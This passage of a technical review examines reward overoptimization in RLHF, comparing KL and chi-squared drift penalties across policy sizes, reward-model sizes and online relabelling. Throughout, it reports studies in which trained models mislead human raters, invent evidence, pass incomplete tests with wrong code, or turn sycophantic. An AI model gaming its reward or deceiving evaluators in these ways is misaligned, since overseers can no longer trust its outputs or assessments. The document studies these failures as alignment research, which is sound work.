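| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
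| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The raters hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Reinforcement learning itself didn't cause the problem either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and raters accepted wrong outputs far less often.

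The programming result needs qualifying because its reward was not a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train one, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, having noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests. Raters' verdicts correlated with this reward at 0.59, almost as strongly as with one another (0.63) and more strongly than with true correctness (0.49). The reward therefore approximated the raters' judgment well, but both could miss errors that simple tests don't reveal. After training, incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas earlier ones typically failed the first.

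The question-answering results depend on time pressure. Raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too little time to read it carefully. Even before training, they were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers. People with more time might be harder to mislead, but many of the ratings developers collect are made at least as quickly.

Ranking regularizers by human approval could therefore favour whichever penalty does least to stop the policy from becoming persuasive. Sun and colleagues' Jensen-Shannon policy hints at this, since it ranked first on preference but narrowly last on factual accuracy. An experiment that measured both approval and correctness, as Wen and colleagues did, would be more informative than one that only replaced the gold model with human raters.

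OpenAI met a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good and users in small-scale tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Because the update combined several changes, we can't tell how much each one contributed, and OpenAI did not report a comparison of drift penalties.

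The failures in these human-data studies differ in how likely the starting policy was to produce them, which matters for the choice of penalty. The starting policy would almost never have written the garbled Reddit summaries, so a chi-squared penalty should suppress them much more strongly than a KL penalty. Flattery and long answers, however, are common before training, and Wen and colleagues found that their policy already invented evidence before training and did so more convincingly afterwards. Chi-squared has no obvious advantage against these faults, because a policy can make them much worse with only modest changes in probability.

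## Larger policies and larger reward models

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B parameters. The larger policy gained less from training but overoptimized no sooner. Later experiments with larger models have produced conflicting results on whether larger policies exploit a reward more. Few of these experiments compare methods for preventing it, so claims about how policy size affects the ranking of penalties rest mostly on inference.

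### The original test of policy size

Gao and colleagues optimized both policies against a 12M proxy, then repeated the test with a 3B proxy and got similar results. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score but gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although the researchers had expected the 6B policy to overoptimize earlier. The 6B policy also drifted less from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

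Their tentative explanation treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. The KL-penalized optimum reweights the reference policy by reward, much as Bayes' rule reweights a prior by the evidence. A larger model is a better prior because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, but the evidence from the proxy stays the same.

Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests another explanation, although they did not vary policy size. In their model, the spread of gold reward among the reference policy's responses, σ, scales the attainable gain but not how far it is worth letting the policy drift from the reference. If a larger policy writes more uniformly good responses, its σ is smaller, so it gains less by the time the data run out, which happens at the same KL. Measuring σ for policies of several sizes would be an easy way to check whether it shrinks as policies grow.

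Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their laws to more capable systems. They thought the laws might break down once models could actively manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. Comparing two policy sizes a factor of five apart could not reveal such a threshold.

Thresholds had already appeared in simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks to control traffic, set pandemic policy, dose insulin and play an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied the networks' parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. True reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a particular size. In a traffic task like the one described earlier, with average speed as the flawed reward, smaller networks let a self-driving car merge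 onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions diverged from those of a trusted policy. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, average Jensen-Shannon divergence scored 88.9% on one traffic task and 45.2% on the pandemic task. A measure based on Hellinger distance, another way to compare distributions, scored 74.1% and 88.1% respectively, so the better measure depended on the task. These networks learned everything from the reward, whereas language models are first trained on human text, so the detection thresholds may not apply to them.

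### The widest range of sizes in a gold-model experiment

Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. This gold judge matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to relabel story pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6B to 14B parameters on the new labels. *Answer-only* proxies learned from labelled examples to give a verdict directly. *Reasoning* proxies wrote out their reasoning first and learned through GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several outputs for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

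They used these proxies to train policies of 0.6B to 8B by online DPO. When they varied the size of either the policy or the proxy, they held the other at 4B. The gold judge compared snapshots of the policies, and they converted the results to Elo ratings, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only proxies did at every size. But when used as rewards, the answer-only proxies led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The table shows the four comparisons that varied policy size, all with 4B proxies.

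| Policy | Lead of answer-only proxy in peak gold Elo (95% interval) | Step of peak gold Elo with reasoning proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −35 (−134 to 49) | Near the end, about 460 |
| 1.7B | 113 (43 to 176) | Near the end, about 460 |
| 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | About 320 |
| 8B | 302 (158 to 573) | About 130 |

Answer-only proxies showed no advantage with the 0.6B policy but were far ahead with the 8B policy. This comparison ranked reward models, not regularizers, but it shows that rankings in a gold-model testbed can depend on policy size. Unlike policy size, proxy size had no steady effect on the lead. With a 4B policy, the lead was 41, 145, 135, 41 and 269 points as the proxy grew from 0.6B to 14B.

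With reasoning proxies, the 8B policy reached the highest peak of the four sizes but started to decline much sooner. With answer-only proxies, larger policies reached higher ratings, and the 8B policy was still near its best at step 450. The earlier decline with reasoning proxies seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' result, but they compared peaks by KL, while Raychev and colleagues compared them by training step. If a larger policy's KL grows faster per step, it could peak at an earlier step without peaking at a lower KL. The surviving KL records are too heavily processed to check this.

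The declines were real overoptimization by the testbed's definition. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4B reasoning proxy's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two ratings come from separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.)

Even among snapshots of the same reasoning proxy, static accuracy did not reliably predict how well each worked as a reward. The snapshot from step 250 of the proxy's training agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs, and the one from step 300 agreed on 82.3%, but the earlier snapshot made a better reward. Policy training changes which stories a proxy judges, and some of its mistakes affect a DPO update more than others, so two proxies with the same error rate can train very different policies.

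Raychev and colleagues also varied β with an answer-only proxy. Peak gold Elo was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest penalty they tried. It generally rose as β fell, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Offline DPO deteriorated badly at similarly low values in the experiments described earlier, but here the best setting may lie below 0.002, at least for runs of 260 steps. The sweep varied only the strength of the KL penalty, so it can't be used to compare KL with any alternative.

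A different judge did not confirm the advantage of answer-only proxies. Raychev and colleagues had Qwen3-235B compare the best snapshots from two settings, both with 4B policies. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 pairs (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%). The gold Elo gaps in those settings, 135 and 269 points, imply about 60 wins. The audit is inconclusive about which type of proxy is better, but it suggests that the gold judge's scores overstate the difference.

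The gold judge may favour answer-only proxies because it is an answer-only model from the same family. It also missed that, in one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot opened with the same line. The judge sees only one pair at a time, so it had little chance of detecting this repetition. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

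### Do larger policies exploit a fixed reward more?

Larger policies also gain less at sizes well beyond 6B. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9B to 200B against a fixed 32B reward model. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. The larger policies started with higher scores and had less room to improve, so their smaller gains don't imply more exploitation of the reward model.

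Studies that measured exploitation directly reached conflicting results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against deliberately incomplete tests. The share of programs that did well on those tests but failed almost all of the full test suite was 8% for a 1.5B model, 48% at 7B and 65% at 14B. Models of 7B to 8B from three families all ended between 45% and 50%.

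Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found almost no effect of policy size. They trained 7B, 14B and 32B policies to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against checklists, and a panel of three stronger models checked the grades. Early in training, all three panel models rejected about 39% of the checklist items for which a policy had just begun to earn credit. That share rose by about 25 points at every size. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the 7B policy, step 200 for the 14B and step 400, the last checkpoint of the run, for the 32B. Larger policies therefore did not consistently peak sooner, although each size had only one run.

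*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models exploited the reward less, the opposite of the coding result. However, a 32B model still exploited it 11.9% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

These results may differ because some exploits are harder than others. Cheating a test suite takes some understanding of how the tests work, which the 1.5B model may have lacked. A model can earn undeserved credit on a checklist just by vaguely mentioning the right topic, and a 7B model already does that well. Where a larger model can solve more problems, it earns more of its reward from real solutions and gains less from exploits.

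The amount of reinforcement learning also matters, separately from size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with extensive reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited the same tasks substantially more often. Someone comparing an older, smaller model with a newer, larger one could easily mistake this effect for an effect of size.

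### Do larger reward models remove the errors?

Larger proxies delayed the peak in the original testbed. They also helped in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, even when the proxy was larger than the policy. With a 4B policy and answer-only proxies, peak gold Elo rose from 1,488 with a 4B proxy to 1,549 with an 8B proxy and 1,719 with a 14B proxy. Reasoning proxies improved less steadily, with peaks of 1,507 at 8B and 1,451 at 14B.

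Mahmoud and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader. For the 7B medical policy, the share of new credits that the panel rejected then stayed between 15% and 21% throughout training. Across all their main runs, the weaker grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits. But both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, left the required point unstated, or addressed a related topic. If the remaining errors are also as rare as before, a better grader might reduce the damage without changing which penalty works best.

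The better grader could not correct flaws in the checklist. When the panel judged medical answers without the checklist, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% of prompts, because training had made answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. A larger reward model brings the proxy's scores closer to the judge's, but does not fix differences between the judge's scores and the intended goal.

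The benefit of a larger reward model is less certain with human preferences. Hou and colleagues trained the same 9B policy with a 9B and a 32B reward model. The policy's average score on five benchmarks was 50.7 before training, 52.3 with the smaller reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. But on AlignBench, which tests general alignment with human preferences, the smaller reward model gave clearly better results. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data. This problem would not appear in gold-model experiments with clean labels.

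Parameter count is also a weak guide to how well reward models from different developers resist exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, ranging from 0.6B to 20B parameters, on pairs containing a good response and a response designed to exploit the reward model. On most types of exploit, the 20B model did worse than several smaller ones, including models of 3B and 8B.

### What size does to a ranking

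A stronger policy can change how often an overrated response appears, and a stronger reward model can change how much it is overrated. The earlier example with an ordinary, a good and an overrated terrible response (gold rewards 0, 1 and −5) shows how each change affects the advantage of the chi-squared penalty. In every row, the ordinary response keeps its 90% probability and each penalty is set to its best strength.

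| Probability of terrible response | Its proxy score | Gold reward, KL | Gold reward, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (original example) | 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Chi-squared does better in every row, but its lead shrinks from 0.38 in the original example to between 0.10 and 0.22 in the others. If the larger policy makes the terrible response rarer, both penalties work well and the choice between them matters less. If it makes that response more common, perhaps because it can carry out an exploit that a smaller model could not, neither penalty helps much. In the last row, the policy is more prone to the exploit and the reward model is more accurate. The first change outweighs the second, and both policies do far worse than in the original example.

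The order can reverse if the rare response is excellent and the reward model scores it accurately. Suppose its gold and proxy rewards are both 3, its starting probability is 0.1%, and a developer keeps the coefficients that suited the original example (0.29 for KL and 0.05 for chi-squared). The KL policy then reaches a gold reward of 2.75, while the chi-squared policy reaches only 1.06. To match KL, the developer would have to lower the chi-squared coefficient to about 0.001. As reward models improve, more of the rare responses they rate highly should be good, so a penalty that did best with a poor proxy could become needlessly restrictive with a good one.

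It is still unclear which effect dominates when policies and reward models grow together. A curve fitted to Raychev and colleagues' results associates each doubling of policy size with 176 Elo points and each doubling of proxy size with 136 for answer-only proxies, compared with 119 and 116 for reasoning proxies. But no run paired the 8B policy with a proxy larger than 4B, so applying the fit to joint growth requires extrapolation. The better way to divide 12B parameters between policy and proxy also depended on the type of proxy. With answer-only proxies, an 8B policy and a 4B proxy scored 1,645, averaged over each run's five best snapshots, while a 4B policy and an 8B proxy scored 1,513. With reasoning proxies, the 8B policy and 4B proxy scored lower, at 1,402 compared with 1,488.

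Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust, but Gao and colleagues note that the policy in that study was scaled along with the reward model. This suggests that the benefit of a better reward model outweighed the risk from a stronger policy. However, Bai and colleagues measured robustness by comparing reward models trained on separate splits of the data, which can miss exploits that fool both models.

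Direct evidence is mixed on whether methods keep their advantage with larger models. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a small model to select training prompts, and the selection also improved a larger model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied a training method that reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7B to 20B. In a small test at 70B, the method reduced hacking in none of the runs, and hacking rose by 23% on average.

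*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared several remedies in the gold-model testbed, using policies of about 1B to 3B parameters. Its own method gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages or discourages it, and it had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of alternatives including ensembles. The sizes span only a factor of three, and the judge changed at the largest size, so this is limited evidence that the ranking would hold for larger policies.

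OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their current models. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from late 2024, has 671B parameters and uses 37B of them for each token. Hou and colleagues' 200B policy comes closest to that total, but they did not compare penalties. The largest policy in the direct tests of chi-squared against KL had 1.4B parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 500 times as many in total and uses 26 times as many per token.

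## Online training with fresh samples and fresh labels

Large-scale training can also differ from the testbed in where its samples and labels come from. A drift penalty keeps the responses a proxy scores close to the ones it was trained on. If a developer keeps labelling new responses and retraining the proxy on them, the two sets of responses may stay close under any penalty, and the choice of divergence might matter less.

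### Four training arrangements

| Arrangement | Responses the proxy scores | Responses in the proxy's training data | What limiting drift guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | Samples from the reference policy | Usually samples from the reference policy | Overrated responses that surface only in a large sample |
| Offline preference optimization | None, because the policy's own probabilities act as the reward | A fixed file of labelled pairs | Probability moving to responses that appear in no pair |
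| Reinforcement learning, frozen reward model | Samples from the current policy | Usually samples from the reference policy | The policy moving to text on which the proxy has no data |
| Reinforcement learning, retrained reward model | Samples from the current policy | Samples from recent policies, often with the older ones | Errors that the policy can exploit before the next labels arrive |

Theorists call the match between the two sets of responses *coverage*. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) defines it using the average of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over responses from the policy π, where μ is the distribution that supplied the labelled responses. A dataset has global coverage C if this average is at most C for every possible policy. Partial coverage requires this only for the optimal policy. Global coverage is a strong requirement. If μ produces some response once in 100,000 tries, a policy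 that always gives that response has an average ratio of 100,000, so C must be at least that large.

Subtracting 1 from the average gives the chi-squared divergence of the policy from μ. When the labelled responses come from the reference policy, a chi-squared penalty limits the same quantity that coverage measures, which helps explain why Huang and colleagues could prove guarantees for it in offline training. Once the labelled responses come from a later policy, μ is no longer the reference policy, and distance from the reference policy no longer measures coverage.

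Fresh labels narrow only the proxy-judge gap. If the judge likes flattery, new labels from the same judge will reward it again.

### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of fresh samples in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. For each of four public datasets, they trained an 11B gold preference model and relabelled the data with it. The offline runs trained a 770M policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs trained a 770M proxy on the same pairs, froze it, and used it to label new responses from the policy. Both used the IPO loss, and both had the same information about the gold model's preferences because they used the same relabelled pairs.

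Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets and generally did better at equal KL. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena data. The tuning favoured offline training, since Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs from a sweep of learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths but used only one setting online.

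To find the cause of the gap between online and offline training, the researchers saved every pair that an online run had generated, shuffled the order, and trained offline on them. This gave the offline policy the same coverage as the online one, but it hardly helped except on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm, so samples can be slightly out of date. Training offline on pairs from a finished online policy, whose responses were much better, also failed to close the gap. The most useful offline datasets had at least one response in each pair from the starting policy.

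Accuracy on labelled pairs did not explain the gap between online and offline training either. When used as classifiers, offline policies picked the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs. Online policies scored below 50% but still wrote better responses. The frozen proxies were more accurate than both, but their accuracy fell as the online policy drifted. The online runs eventually overoptimized too. Increasing the policy size to 3B and 11B parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

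These experiments did not vary the type of penalty, but they give a reason to distrust rankings of penalties from offline training. The probability of the preferred responses in the data fell furthest in offline training, so the policy was moving probability to text that nobody had labelled. A penalty may do well offline because it corrects this problem, which fresh samples largely avoid.

### A formula for repeated relabelling

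Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict what fresh labels would add. Suppose training covers a total distance d = √KL in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. A round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) in gold reward. Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which exceeds the result of a single round by b·d·log k. With the earlier illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at d = 4.48 with a gold reward of 1.79. Four rounds over the same distance add 0.4 × 4.48 × log 4 = 2.49, for a total of about 4.28. Relabelling leaves the term in a unchanged, so it doesn't recover the reward that a policy loses to ordinary noise in the proxy's scores.

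The derivation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that √KL adds up across rounds. But b could change. It should fall if each new reward model trains on all the labels so far. It could rise if human raters find better responses harder to tell apart, as with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, because new labels will then be noisier. √KL adds up when every round pushes the policy in the same direction, for example when training repeatedly shifts the mean of a normal distribution, but later rounds could also undo earlier ones.

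The formula also grows without limit as k increases, which can't be right. At d = 4.48, Mroueh's bound limits the gain to 6.34 standard deviations for normally distributed rewards, and the formula gives a larger gain from 13 rounds onward. With 13 rounds, each round covers a KL of only about 0.12, which is in the early part of training where Gao and colleagues already doubted their law. They expected a limit on k but left finding it to later work.

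Wolf and colleagues came closest to testing the prediction. In each of their four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7B gold model labelled them, and PPO ran against a newly trained proxy. Gold reward improved in each round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third. A log k term predicts diminishing gains (from one round to four, log k rises by 0.69, 0.41 and then 0.29), but many other formulas would also fit them. The experiment gave every round a full run instead of dividing a fixed distance among the rounds, and it didn't estimate a and b by round, so both assumptions remain untested.

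The experiment shows that the location of the labelled data matters as well as its amount. Policies trained against the first round's proxy fell to negative gold scores beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at high KL even when the proxy was trained only on the latest batch, which was no larger than the first. Training the proxy on the batches from all rounds did better still.

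The best results came from restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that keeps training without restarts. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied by then, which leaves few differences for new labels to capture. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Fresh labels seem to be much better at preventing overoptimization than at reversing it.

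### Reweighting old labels

New labels are expensive, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get part of the benefit of new labels from old ones. Their method periodically retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, weighting each pair by the same product of probability ratios that Nguyen and colleagues used to correct offline methods, so that pairs the current policy would be likely to write count for more. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and bounded weights, this yields the best reward model of the chosen type for the current policy's responses.

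With limited data, a few huge weights can dominate. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of examples by the average squared weight, which here is (1 + χ²)², where χ² is the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. At χ² = 9, 90,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 900. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

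The table gives win rates in percent against reference responses, as judged by the gold model, an 8B Skywork reward model. "Two stages" means the proxy reward model was retrained once during the run, and "three stages" means it was retrained twice.

| Task and policy | DPO | Frozen reward model | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
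| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method beat the frozen reward model in every row. With three stages, it also won by 70.4% to 57.0% when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge.

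Most of the improvement probably came from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the reweighting. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also made the penalty measure drift from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed test on the 1B summarizer, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the penalty while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full two-stage method reached 68.6%. Varying only the flattening power moved the win rate between 70.0% and 74.3% in no consistent direction, so a 1.1-point difference is little evidence that retraining the reward model helped. The weights were so close to equal that any difference between the retrained reward model and the original would be due almost entirely to chance.

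This is still evidence that what a penalty measures drift from may matter more than which divergence it uses. Weakening the original KL penalty also raised PPO's gold score, but PPO with that penalty did not match the full method at any strength.

Offline DPO beats the frozen reward model in three of the table's six rows, which also complicates Tang and colleagues' result. However, those comparisons change the algorithm as well as the source of samples, and each uses one seed. Ackermann and colleagues also found that offline methods did better when preference data was scarce, and online methods did better when it was plentiful.

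### What theory proves about online sampling

Wu and colleagues analysed the other extreme, in which a new label arrives at every step. In their first algorithm, the current and previous policies each generate a response to a prompt, and a judge picks one. The algorithm refits the reward to all comparisons so far, adds a bonus for responses whose reward is still uncertain, and switches to the policy that is optimal for this adjusted reward. Over T steps, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only as log T. A second algorithm uses the derivative of the optimal policy, instead of an explicit bonus, to choose what to sample, and ends with a shortfall proportional to 1/T. Both results hold for a broad family of f-divergences.

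The objective is flat at the best policy, so a small error in the estimated reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The squared error falls roughly as 1/t after t labels, so the total loss up to T grows like the sum of 1/t, which is about log T.

The choice of divergence affects only a constant in the bound, which depends on how strongly an error in reward changes the optimal policy's probabilities. For a response whose probability has changed by a factor u, that sensitivity is 1/(u·f″(u)). It equals 1 for reverse KL, u for forward KL, and 1/(1 + 2u) for the mixture of chi-squared and KL. If a response has become ten times as likely, the same error has about a twentieth of the effect under the mixture as under reverse KL, and ten times the effect under forward KL. But the bound uses the most sensitive response. Under the mixture, this is a response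 whose probability has fallen toward zero, and its sensitivity is close to 1, so the guaranteed improvement over reverse KL can be very small.

In simulations with ten possible responses and a linear reward, the mixture also had a smaller shortfall than KL. Neither this nor the theorem shows that the mixture gives better responses, because Wu and colleagues measure each divergence's shortfall against the best policy under that same penalty. An extremely strict penalty would keep both the learned policy and the best policy close to the reference policy, so the shortfall and the gain in reward would both be almost zero.

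The theorem also makes the favorable assumptions that the true reward belongs to a known, finite set of candidates and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pure chi-squared fails the theorem's conditions, so only the mixture qualifies. Ackermann and colleagues instead assume that no available reward model matches human judgment exactly. The best-fitting reward model then depends on which responses the data contains, and even with unlimited labels on the reference policy's responses, a proxy can misjudge a later policy's responses.

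### Do fresh labels make the divergence less important?

In theory, switching from one smooth f-divergence to another does little more than rescale the penalty coefficient β, provided that each round of relabelling moves the policy only a short distance and the penalty measures drift from the policy that began the round. When probabilities change only slightly, every smooth f-divergence is approximately f″(1)/2 times the average of (u − 1)², where u is the ratio of new to old probability, so the divergences differ mainly by a constant factor.

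The table shows the reward lead per round that would make a response a thousand times as likely over a whole run, assuming the rounds contribute equally.

| Rounds | Rise per round | Lead under reverse KL | Lead under chi-squared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 6.9β | 1,998β | 289 |
| 4 | 5.6-fold | 1.7β | 9.2β | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1.4-fold | 0.35β | 0.83β | 2.4 |

With more rounds the ratio approaches 2, and halving the chi-squared coefficient would then make the two penalties equivalent. More rounds also improve coverage. If training shifts a normal distribution, the average ratio between the policy and its labelled data is exp(2·KL). This average is more than 10¹⁷ if training reaches a KL of 20 in one round, but only about 12 in each round if training gets there in four equal shifts.

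The argument fails if the penalty stays anchored to the original reference policy, as it usually does. Under chi-squared, a response then needs a reward lead of 1,998β to become a thousand times more likely, however many labels have confirmed that it is good. Fresh labels could therefore make chi-squared's strictness a disadvantage, which would reverse the ranking instead of making it irrelevant.

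Frontier developers may also take many policy steps between relabellings, training against a frozen reward model until new labels arrive. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week. A proxy can stop being useful for training much sooner than that. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the 8B policy trained with a reasoning proxy reached its early peak after only about 25,000 prompts. Wolf and colleagues used rounds long enough that the first ended in collapse, and a little overoptimization remained even in the fourth.

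However, the trade-off between gold reward and KL got worse when Ackermann and colleagues retrained their reward model every 25,000 or 50,000 samples instead of every 100,000. They suspect that PPO's value function, which predicts reward, needed time to become accurate again after they reset it at each retraining. They collected no new labels. With fresh labels, more frequent retraining would help only if the benefit of those labels outweighed this effect.

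Policy drift between relabellings is a better guide than their number to how much the choice of divergence matters. At a KL of around 1 per round, measured from the latest policy, tuned penalties should behave similarly. At a KL of 20 or more, the choice of divergence can matter as much as it does with a frozen reward model.

### Divergences compared offline and online

Few experimenters have compared divergences in more than one of the four arrangements. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use a KL penalty, and that researchers often drop alternatives when they move on to their next model.

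Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They tested several divergences, each both offline with a version of DPO and online with PPO. For each divergence, offline training achieved more reward at a given amount of drift, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found.

When Wang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward in online training, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon made PPO unstable because their values varied too widely for the value function to learn. Both penalties worked better when added to the training loss. A ranking of penalties subtracted from the reward would therefore partly reflect how stable PPO is with each one.

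The published formulas make the comparison harder to interpret. The reward version penalizes the policy's own samples by f(u), but an f-divergence requires f(u)/u. The loss version swaps the two distributions, which turns reverse KL into forward KL. If the code follows these formulas, offline and online runs with the same name used different penalties.

In a larger offline test, Wang and colleagues trained a 2.8B model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Reverse KL had the highest accuracy on preference pairs, at 67.2%, followed by Jensen-Shannon at 66.8% and forward KL at 54.3%. Diversity ranked in the opposite order. They also trained PPO counterparts, but used GPT-4 to compare each with the DPO version for the same divergence, so the experiment cannot show whether the divergences rank in the same order online. In the film-review experiment, PPO optimized the true reward,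 so there was no proxy to overoptimize.

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, also use several divergences online, but they estimate the divergence between responses with above-average and below-average reward, and train the policy to separate them. Drift from the reference policy still enters the objective through the logarithm of the probability ratio, as in DPO. In their experiments, mixing this objective with an offline preference loss reduced reward hacking when the reward came from a learned model, which suggests that old labels can help anchor online training.

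The only other evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' offline runs and Laidlaw and colleagues' PPO runs against a frozen proxy. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL in both, but the differences were within the noise. The two experiments used different models, tasks and judges, and neither collected new labels during training. Wolf and colleagues' pipeline could compare the two penalties with new labels. It already relabels four times with a 410M policy, so it would need only a second penalty and a sweep of coefficients for each.

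## Long training runs and current practice at large laboratories

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, says that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or 5.3 million responses. The limit on response length was 32,768 tokens, later raised to 65,536. Gold-model runs also often last thousands of steps, but their responses are far shorter. In runs like DeepSeek's, a KL penalty measured from a fixed reference policy can block useful changes, so large laboratories have either updated the reference policy or dropped the penalty. However, most of the published runs reward answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about learned rewards.

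### How drift builds up

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that continued, a run ten times as long would reach about a hundred times the KL. Longer responses also increase KL, because the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens (*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, 2026). At 0.01 nats per token (a nat is a log-ratio of 1), KL is about 0.5 nats for a 48-token summary and 300 nats for a 30,000-token chain of reasoning.

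A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 however large the summed drift is, and with β = 0.001 a penalty on that drift would subtract 0.3 from the long response's reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on training a 1.5B model for about 16,000 GPU-hours, describes how the KL term comes to dominate the loss while the policy's updates shrink. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), reports that training usually stalls after a few hundred steps.

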